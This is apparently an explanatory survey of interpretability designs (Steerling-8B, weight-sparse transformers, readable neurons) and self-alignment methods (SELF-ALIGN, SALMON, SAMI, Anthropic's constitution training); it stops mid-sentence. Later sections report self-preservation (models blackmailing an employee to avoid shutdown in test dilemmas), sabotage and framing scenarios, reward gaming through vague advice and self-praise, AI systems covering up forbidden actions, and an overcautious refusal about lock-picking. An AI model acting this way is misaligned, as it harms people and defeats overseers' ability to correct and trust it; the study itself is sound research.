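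By Guide Labs' measure, known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the scores and the residual for 12.4%. The company does not say how the 87.6% divides between the two, which is the figure a user would most want. Unknown concepts outnumber known ones three to one, and four times as many can be active at once.

Some unknown concepts are easy to understand. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, the word for "you" in six languages, and broken characters. But somebody had to find and name these after training, so understanding them still required post-hoc interpretability.

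The 87.6% can also mislead because the measure ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose known concepts add 5 points to a word's score, unknown concepts subtract 4.5 and the residual adds 1. Concepts then account for 9.5 of the 10.5 points of movement, or 90%, but the final score is 1.5, and two-thirds of it comes from the residual. Removing the residual is a better test. Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026), its announcement of the model, that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That result is consistent with the harm from leaving the residual out during training, because a model may need it to learn well but depend on it less afterwards.

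Guide Labs checked the names in a study with nine people. For each of 100 concepts, participants saw only the words unusually common in text with that label and proposed a name for the concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and called the words incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated several names without knowing where each came from. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names by other participants 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts 2.72 or less.

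So the names describe the labelled text well, at least where the words form a clear group. The study did not involve Steerling. The company checked separately whether the model's internal directions match the names, by having Mistral Small compare each name with the words its direction favours most. The average score was 3.77 out of 5. Mistral Small had also written the names, so a check by people would be more convincing here too.

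### Hidden information in a named concept

A concept can also carry information that isn't in its name, a problem known as leakage. Suppose "sports" has an activation of 0.9 in reports on men's matches and 0.7 in reports on women's. The model could then use gender to choose its words while the display showed only "sports", and every contribution would still be numerically correct. Guide Labs illustrates the problem with the same two concepts and accepts that exact contributions don't rule it out.

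During the main training run, the company often replaced the model's activations with the true labels, eventually in about half of cases. A label only records whether a concept is present, so it can't carry additional meaning. In a smaller model, phasing out the replacement completely lowered the match between words and names from about 3.7 to 2.6. The company also phased it out in the final stage of Steerling's training, because a model in use has no labels to rely on, but the match stayed at 3.77.

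None of the published measures tests for leakage directly, though. The match covers only the words most strongly associated with a concept, and the overlap measure compares known with unknown concepts and detects only linear relationships. A direct test would train a classifier to guess gender from the activation of "sports" alone. There are more than 33,000 activations, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1, so they could carry a lot of such information.

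### Steering against prompting

If the concepts drive the output, strengthening one should change what the model writes. Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts by adding each concept's direction to the model's internal state at a chosen layer and every layer after it. It then used Mistral Small to rate each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept, and from 0 to 2 on quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality), which is low if either rating is low.

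| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After final training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but made the writing worse. At first, steering failed to activate about a third of the concepts at any strength. The company attributes this to the absence of such interventions in training, so it added short phases that trained the model to respond to them. Steering then scored almost as well as prompting had before. The company did not publish a new prompting score for the improved model, so there is no fair comparison of the two methods.

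These results fall well short of the claim in Guide Labs' announcement that steering could replace thousands of safety-training examples. The published test used random topics, and getting a model to write more about cooking is far from getting it to reliably refuse to help with a crime. Steering through the layers also gives up the formula's main advantage. The formula can predict the effect of changing a concept at the last step, but not the effect of a change that first passes through several layers of the backbone.

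### Behind the concept layer

Most of the computation happens in the backbone, which is as hard to interpret as any other transformer. In an example from Guide Labs, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling recommends spreading the risk. The concepts that contributed most to one passage of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe what the passage is about, but don't show how the model arrived at its advice or whether it would have said the same about a government bond. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit, calling Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

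Steerling offers two other kinds of trace, but neither fills the gap. One estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output, by gradually changing a blank into the actual word and adding up the effects on the score. This works better than in most language models because Steerling has learned to treat a blank as missing information, but it doesn't show what the model did with the words. The other trace finds passages in the training data that resemble the output. The announcement said these passages drove the output, but the later paper says the method measures similarity and makes no claim about causes.

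A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Removing a concept does change the scores at the last step, so the objection, taken literally, is wrong about that step. But the backbone may already have determined the answer by then, with the concepts only describing it. At first, pushing the backbone towards a concept did not always activate the unit with that name, which gives this worry some support.

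Outside researchers could settle much of this by testing the model, since its weights are public. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running it on a DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop computer, but only as a demonstration. All the measurements of Steerling given here come from Guide Labs itself. The most useful experiments would be to search for leaked information and to compare Steerling with an ordinary model trained on the same data, using post-hoc tools on the ordinary model.

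Other designs try to make the backbone itself readable. The Prototype Transformer replaces attention with learned vectors, called prototypes, that collect information from the text over different distances. Some prototypes come to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman", although the training data has no concept labels. This puts recognisable parts inside the computation instead of at its end. Its developers report good results on standard language tests.

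## Weight-sparse transformers: making circuits small enough to read

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained so that nearly all of its weights, the connections between its parts, are zero. So few connections remain that researchers can sometimes trace how the model does a simple task, from input to output. OpenAI published the method in November 2025. The design aims to make the earlier steps of the computation readable, not just the end as in Steerling-8B. But a year later, several researchers reported that the neurons of ordinary models are easier to understand than most of the field had believed.

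### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

For every token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel, and each layer adds something to the channels. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and between them are layers of neurons. In its simplest form, a neuron computes an activation

a = f(r · x)

and adds a · w to the stream. Here x is the current stream, r holds the neuron's input weights, w holds its output weights, and f is a function that turns most negative sums into roughly zero. In a model with 2,048 channels, r and w contain 2,048 numbers each, so a single neuron has 4,096 connections.

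Many neurons also seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) describes one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the two terms are often confused. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is only one possible cause of it.

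If superposition is the cause, nobody can interpret the neurons one by one. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which Rodrigues and Kang tried on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. But a sparse autoencoder is a second model that approximates the first, so an explanation built on it may partly describe the autoencoder instead of the original model.

### Training with zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, the share they kept fell from 100% to its final level, which was about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons or channels.

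The researchers then looked for circuits, meaning the parts and connections that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, a variable is either a set or a string, and the model must predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows its name. For each task, a pruning program searched for the parts to keep by minimising

task loss + λ · (number of parts kept)

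where λ sets how heavily size counts. The program froze every discarded part at its average activation over ordinary code. The finished circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer.

The researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary ("dense") one that had the same loss on general code, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When they removed only the circuit for a task from the network, performance on that task fell severely.

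### Closing a quotation mark

One of the 20 tasks is to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections.

The first step happens at the opening quotation mark, in the earliest layer of neurons. One neuron activates positively for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

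The second step is an attention head in layer 10. An attention head compares a "query" number at the current token with a "key" at each token so far, and copies "values" mostly from the tokens where the two match best. In this head the key comes from the detector neuron and the value comes from the type neuron. Suppose the match is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at three other tokens. The opening mark then receives

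e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 98%

of the attention, and the head copies the type almost unchanged to the end of the string. A positive value makes the double mark more likely and a negative value the single mark.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think that someone could have found the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

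### A prediction from the circuit

A harder task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. With k opening brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to k/n. A later head produces the double bracket when the average is high enough.

An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets: two brackets among 20 tokens give 0.10, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make it add an extra bracket by placing unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Correctly predicting new mistakes is much better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone. The tests used the complete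 model rather than the pruned circuit, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

This circuit is less tidy, with 283 connections between its six main channels and the rest of the network. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

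### Size, ability and cost

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because training can choose from more possible connections. Scale therefore helps this kind of interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as an open problem. Training on more text doesn't solve it, since that lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

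Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so zeros scattered through a table save little work. Many neurons also stop activating during training. If the same ratio applied at the size of Steerling-8B, a weight-sparse model of equal ability would cost between $16 million and $320 million to train. Better software could reduce the extra compute, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones, and they rule out training a frontier model this way.

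### Bridges to ordinary models

Since sparse models cannot replace frontier models, Gao and colleagues tried to use them as translations of dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" before each layer. Each bridge is a pair of small functions, one to convert the dense model's internal state into the sparse model's and one to convert it back. Training aims to let a computation start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model alone.

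In the first test, the dense model received a string that began with a double quotation mark. The researchers found the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type, calculated how it would change if the mark were single, and applied that change to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The second test used a channel that is strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon, such as "while True". Transferring the change in this channel made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

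Both tests used hand-picked channels and the same four-layer dense model. They show that the two models represent some of the same information in matching ways, but they don't establish that the dense model closes strings by the same steps.

Another option is to make a trained model sparser, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does for attention layers. In GPT-2, the sparse model's circuits shared only about 40–50% of their parts with the original ones. The procedure had partly reorganised the computation, so a researcher would not learn how the original model worked by reading the sparse version.

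### Are the circuits faithful?

Jacob Drori repeated the work with simple English stories instead of code. One task was to choose the right pronoun after a phrase such as "when Mary smiled". Drori reproduced the main results but argues in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) that the pruned circuits do not match the model's real computation.

This can happen because the pruning formula rewards any small set of parts that gives the right answers, whether or not the full model gets its answers that way. Freezing the other parts at their averages also puts the network in a state it never enters in normal use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imperfect. If the task fails when a circuit is removed, that shows the circuit's parts matter, but not that they play the same roles in the full model. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because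 the circuit predicted the full model's errors.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests, without pruning, whether a single weight has an explanation that holds across all kinds of text. A weight might not have one, because it may belong to several circuits and do something different in each. The tests covered a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, unlike in the dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make single weights easier to understand, at least in models this small.

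### The case that ordinary neurons are already readable

Weight-sparse training takes a lot of compute, partly because it is meant to untangle neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that the neurons of ordinary models already describe a computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons directly to trace circuits.

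In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles.

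Cammarata thinks much apparent polysemanticity comes from concepts growing outwards during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. It depends on how weak an activation the auditor includes and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages. Goodfire's later paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests more exact claims on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied. Given only the description, another model distinguished texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95%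 accuracy. Random texts are easy to rule out, however, so this doesn't show that the descriptions are exact.

Anthropic's contribution looks at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, although it looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs.

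To interpret the output vector w, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a small change at a given layer would make more likely, averaged over many positions in text. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers to check that the outputs had the expected effects. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in text add noise that distorts the J-lens's average, and present an improved version of the tool.

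The 90% and 1% figures measure different things, so they cannot directly confirm each other. Cammarata's measures how many functions a neuron has across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap's measures what a neuron adds at one moment. Both still make it hard to argue that neurons in large models are mostly arbitrary mixtures.

### Readable neurons and readable computation

A list of what each neuron does is like a list of a company's employees and their jobs. It leaves out who passes what to whom. The direct connection from neuron A to a later neuron B has the strength

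r_B · w_A

the match between what A adds to the stream and what B takes from it. A stream with 4,096 channels serves far more neurons than that, so their vectors have to overlap. Even two random directions of length one typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64. Almost every pair of neurons therefore has some connection, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. A paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls such useless or harmful connections interference weights, and explains that they can hide a computation even when every part of it has a clear meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, likewise expects the crowding to be in the residual stream and not in the neurons.

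Weight-sparse training addresses this problem. If A adds to four of 2,048 channels and B takes input from four, each set chosen independently at random, fewer than 1% of such pairs have a channel in common. The direct connection is exactly zero in all the others. The 2026 findings on neurons therefore weaken one reason for building sparse models, but not this one.

The number of neurons also affects whether people can read a circuit. Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step and raise the loss by only 2.9%. The forum user inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this figure left out a group of neurons that the model always uses, and applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model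 to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is too many for anyone to follow by hand, even if each one is clear.

The choice of text could also make the results look better than they are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for the same tests on nonsense, on patterns new to the model, and on prompts written to defeat its safety training. People most need to understand a model when it behaves unexpectedly, and descriptions based on ordinary text may fail in those cases.

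A developer who mainly wants to adjust a topic or flag dangerous content may be able to use readable neurons in an ordinary model instead of a special architecture, such as a sparse network or a concept layer like Steerling's. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in ordinary open-weight models and used them to steer behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

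Replying to Gao's announcement of the sparse models, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuits behind a model's goals and principles, which must involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect such circuits to be extremely large even in a sparse model, and think that reading them may require AI tools. They suggest starting more narrowly, with a sparse model that has bridges to a frontier model and is trained only on text involving one important behaviour, such as deception.

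## SELF-ALIGN: training a model on answers it writes from a list of principles

SELF-ALIGN turns a base model into an assistant with very little human labour. People write a short list of principles and a few examples, which the base model uses to answer hundreds of thousands of questions. The model is then trained on its own answers. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used this method to make Dromedary, an assistant based on Meta's 65-billion-parameter model LLaMA. Unlike Steerling-8B or a weight-sparse transformer, Dromedary has an ordinary architecture and is unusual only in its training data.

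### The need for human labels in 2023

In early 2023, developers had two main ways to make an assistant. The first was to pay or recruit people to write and rate answers. Sun and colleagues counted 77,000 human annotations for OpenAI's InstructGPT and 161,000 for the open-source project OpenAssistant. The second was to distil an assistant that someone else had already aligned. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples produced with an OpenAI model, and Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. Distillation was cheap, but it still relied on the human feedback used to train the original assistant. Sun and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither a large annotation budget nor an aligned model to copy.

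### One question in four stages

Suppose someone asks a model whose knowledge ends in 2021 who the US president is in 2025. A good assistant should say that it can't know, but a base model may well make up an answer. SELF-ALIGN trains the model in four stages to give the better response.

The first stage produced about 367,000 prompts. Sun and colleagues showed the base model samples from a set of 175 instructions written by people, and it wrote new ones in the same style. To get more variety, they added 20 types of question that a fixed model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events, real-time information or the law. For each type, the model suggested topics and then wrote questions about them. For example, the type "future events" and the topic "US politics" could lead to the question about 2025.

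In the second stage, the base model is given 16 principles and five worked examples with each prompt it answers. The question about 2025 is one of these examples. In it, the assistant first writes "internal thoughts", noting that the question concerns 2025, that its knowledge ends in 2021, and that the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge therefore apply. It then says that it can't predict the president, names Joe Biden as president when its knowledge ended, and suggests checking a current source. The base model follows the same pattern for new questions. If someone asks how to break into another person's online account, the relevant rule is the one against illegal and harmful activities. After filtering, 258,878 questions with answers remained.

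In the third stage, principle engraving, the researchers remove the principles, examples and thoughts, and fine-tune the base model on only the questions and answers. The model learns to respond carefully to the question about 2025 without instructions in the prompt. This frees about 1,800 tokens in every prompt. The fine-tuned model also did better on alignment tests than the base model did with the full prompt.

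But its answers were often too short, perhaps partly because the long prompt in the second stage left room for only 256 tokens of answer. In the last stage, called verbose cloning, the researchers instructed the model to write at length, had it answer the prompts again, and trained the base model on 358,777 of these longer answers. The reply about 2025, for example, might now also explain when the election takes place.

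### Dromedary's results

The human input was 195 prompts, 16 principles and five examples, fewer than 300 lines in total. That total excludes 910 short exchanges, adapted from the Vicuna project, used to teach the model its identity.

The table shows results on a test in which a model has to pick the better of two answers, as percentages of correct choices.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Other | Overall |
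|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (base model) | 71 | 83 | 72 | 84 | 77 |
| Alpaca 65B | 76 | 85 | 72 | 86 | 79 |
| Dromedary before verbose cloning | 91 | 86 | 74 | 88 | 85 |
| Dromedary, final | 91 | 85 | 74 | 81 | 83 |
| ChatGPT | 95 | 85 | 80 | 91 | 87 |

The test has only about 50 questions per category, so Dromedary's gain in harmlessness amounts to about ten questions, and its gains in helpfulness and honesty to about one each. SELF-ALIGN mainly taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

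On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Dromedary chose the true answer 69% of the time. This was better than GPT-4, although Sun and colleagues had changed how Dromedary ranks the options. When it wrote its own answers, 61% were both true and informative, compared with 53% for the base model and 84% for Vicuna, which has only 13 billion parameters. In general conversation, judged by GPT-4, Dromedary beat Alpaca and OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so developers who could copy ChatGPT got better results that way.

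Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary sometimes made up information in violation of its principles, and sometimes avoided the question. Asked about the weather in New York that day, it gave the city's population and area. The base model, Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 each invented a forecast, and only Vicuna explained that it had no current information. Questions that need real-time information were one of the 20 types in the first stage, so Dromedary had trained for this kind of question. The researchers left human evaluation, and tests of which principles mattered, to future work.

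### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already introduced a related method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. In this method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The model then trains on the rewritten answers. Later it compares pairs of answers and judges which fits a principle better. These judgements replace human labels about harm in the data used to train a reward model.

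Anthropic's Constitutional AI began with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful, because a model has to follow instructions well before it can usefully criticise itself. SELF-ALIGN starts with a base model and applies the principles before the model answers rather than afterwards. The drawback, as Sun and colleagues point out, is that all the principles have to fit into one prompt. Constitutional AI can take them one at a time, so its list can be longer, and by 2023 Claude's had at least 58 principles.

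### A reward model that reads the principles

The same research group added reinforcement learning later in 2023. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe a reward model that takes a list of principles along with each question and answer, and scores the answer by those principles.

To train it, the researchers have a language model write two answers, A and B, and ask the same model which one better satisfies each principle. The preference under a principle is

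ln p(A) − ln p(B)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each choice. Suppose the model favours A with 62% on conciseness and B with 88% on honesty. The preferences are +0.5 and −2.0. The stronger one decides, so B counts as the better answer. The researchers also turn some principles into their opposites at random. If the list asks for dishonesty, the second preference becomes +2.0 and A wins. The reward model therefore has to read the list and can't just learn which answers are good in general.

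This makes it easier to fix problems during training. The assistant soon began to get high scores without improving, by giving vague advice, praising its own answers, and adding unnecessary lessons after solving a problem. In ordinary training from human feedback, developers would collect new ratings to correct this, often every week. Sun and colleagues instead wrote one new principle against each habit and kept the same reward model.

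The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, has 70 billion parameters. It scored 7.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, built on the same base model and trained with more than a million human preferences, scored 6.9. But Dromedary-2 had already scored 6.9 before reinforcement learning, so an improved version of SELF-ALIGN matched Meta's result without SALMON.

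The paper lists Dromedary-2 as using no human preference labels, which is misleading because its reward model was first trained on 160,000 human preferences published by Anthropic. SALMON shows that developers can reuse old human judgements instead of collecting new ones for each model, but not that they can do without human judgements.

### SAMI: learning to follow principles without labels

In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) dropped the reward model and the worked examples. Their method, SAMI, is based on the idea that a base model already weakly connects a principle with the matching behaviour, and that training can strengthen this connection.

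A separate language model writes principles and their opposites, which the researchers combine into short lists called constitutions. The base model then answers the same question under two constitutions, c₁ and c₂. For the answer y₁, written under c₁, training tries to increase

p(y₁ | c₁) / (p(y₁ | c₁) + p(y₁ | c₂))

where p(y₁ | c₁) is the probability of that answer when c₁ is in the prompt. If the constitution makes no difference, the ratio is 50%. If the answer is three times as probable under its own constitution, the ratio is 75%. The full formula also compares the two answers under the same constitution.

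With Mistral-7B, the trained model's answers beat the base model's in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness and 77% on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, which the company Mistral had trained to follow instructions in the usual way, they won 54% on helpfulness and 57% on harmlessness, though the paper's abstract gives 55–57%. Each figure is based on 250 questions, so the standard error is about three points and 54% could easily be a tie. Even a tie would be a good result, because the training used no human labels.

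The judge also rewarded answers for following the principles, but an answer can do that without being good. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model gave instructions, while the trained model refused and recommended a locksmith. Its stated reason, that lock-picking is illegal in most places, is doubtful.

On summaries, the trained Mistral-7B lost to Mistral-7B-Instruct, winning 47% of comparisons, or 44% when a stronger model had written the principles. The larger Mixtral-8x7B won 65% against the same model after training, but it had been slightly ahead before training. It won 63% of comparisons with its own untrained version.

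### How much was already in the base model

SAMI runs for three rounds. Each round restarts from the original base model, using answers from the latest trained version, so in the main experiments the final model is only six parameter updates away from the base model. That is far too little training to teach a model what "helpful" or "concise" means, so SAMI must mostly bring out what the model has already learned. Fränken and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who matched Mistral-7B-Instruct without any training, using a prompt with principles and a few examples of the right style.

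In SELF-ALIGN, LLaMA wrote nearly all of Dromedary's training answers, so it could already behave in the desired way when given the right prompt. Fine-tuning made this behaviour the default.

The methods need few labels partly because the base model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing about honesty, harm and good advice. More recent base models were probably also trained on many chatbot conversations that people posted online. If so, they have indirectly learned from some of the human feedback used to train ChatGPT. SAMI is linked to such feedback more directly, because its principles came from Claude or Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had both already been trained as assistants.

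### Smaller models

If self-alignment brings out what a model has already learned, it should work less well in models that have learned less. SAMI's results on summaries fit this, though they come from only a few models. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B across a wider range of tasks, including coding and mathematics. The base model's answers gave too little signal to learn from, so Govande had the instruction-trained version of Llama write them, which made the method distillation rather than self-alignment.

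The model trained with SAMI followed the principles better than one trained on the same data by ordinary fine-tuning, winning 58% of comparisons. When the judge didn't see the principles, the two did equally well. On school mathematics, SAMI raised another small model's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues tested their methods only on models of 65 and 70 billion parameters. Developers of small models therefore have little reason to rely on self-alignment when they can get answers from a larger model, as they already do for agents.

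### Teaching Claude the reasons

Anthropic has kept developing this approach with much stronger models, and in January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the company wants Claude to reason about values in situations its training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to teach this.

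They used fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model works as an agent inside an organisation and discovers that an employee is about to shut it down. It also has access to emails about that employee's affair, and some models respond with blackmail. Other dilemmas give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training.

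| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 0–1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little until they included good reasons. To get those reasons, the researchers gave Claude instructions about ethics while it wrote the answers, then removed the instructions before training, much as principle engraving does. But SELF-ALIGN also deleted the model's thoughts about which principles applied. Given these results, that may have been a mistake, although nobody has tested this on Dromedary.

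The advice data is more impressive because the AI in it never faces the dilemma itself. Claude writes a scenario in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking the rules, drafts a reply, and then revises it against the relevant part of the constitution. This revision resembles the one in Constitutional AI, and without it the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved behaviour outside the test much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

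Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, the documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned as a base model, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which supports their explanation. So a base model has learned from bad examples as well as good ones, and a small amount of training may bring out the good ones only in some contexts.

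### Does the training carry over?

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Alignment and distrust*, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become more capable, they meet situations less like those in their training. Anthropic's results on this point are encouraging, but the company tested only its own models, mostly its small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

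Seven months later, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey was less optimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell whether they behave well for the reasons they were taught.

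The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training data carries over much better than other data, and their failed attempts illustrate the problem Lindsey describes. But their successes cover a limited set of tests. Lindsey's judgement, which covers later, more capable models, is a better guide to how far developers can currently trust this kind of training.

### Who chooses the principles

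Sun and colleagues wrote Dromedary's 16 principles themselves, borrowing ideas from Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They warned that competing principles could produce unexpected behaviour and said that a wider group should revise the list. In SAMI, another language model writes the principles, and the method's formula doesn't distinguish good principles from bad ones. Some of the constitutions used in training encouraged harmful answers, to provide the contrast the method needs. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use SAMI to make a model follow harmful principles.

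Anthropic, which sells Claude, also writes Claude's constitution. It can add guidelines on specific matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity, but these should never conflict with the constitution. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, welcomed the constitution's publication and argued that sharing and publicly discussing such documents is the best way to develop them. Outsiders can criticise the published constitution, but Anthropic still decides what goes into it.

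Ordinary human feedback combines the judgements of many raters, and what they collectively favour may go unnoticed. Written principles are easier to inspect and dispute, but they let a handful of writers determine how a model treats millions of people. Those writers must also decide when to revise the list as people's values change.

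## Models that grade their own answers

SELF-ALIGN has a model write its own training answers, guided by principles that people chose. Self-rewarding training and internal coherence maximisation (ICM) also leave the judging to the model. In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers and learns to write more like the ones it scored highest. In ICM, a model labels a large set of examples as true or false, looking for labels that are consistent with one another. Both methods have matched or beaten training on human labels in some tests, mostly on subjects the model already knew. The main objection is that a model cannot correct an error in its answers if its judgement contains the same error.

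### Self-rewarding training

An ordinary reward model stays fixed while the language model improves, so its mistakes limit what training can achieve. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made the language model its own judge, so that both could improve together. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They then repeated this loop:

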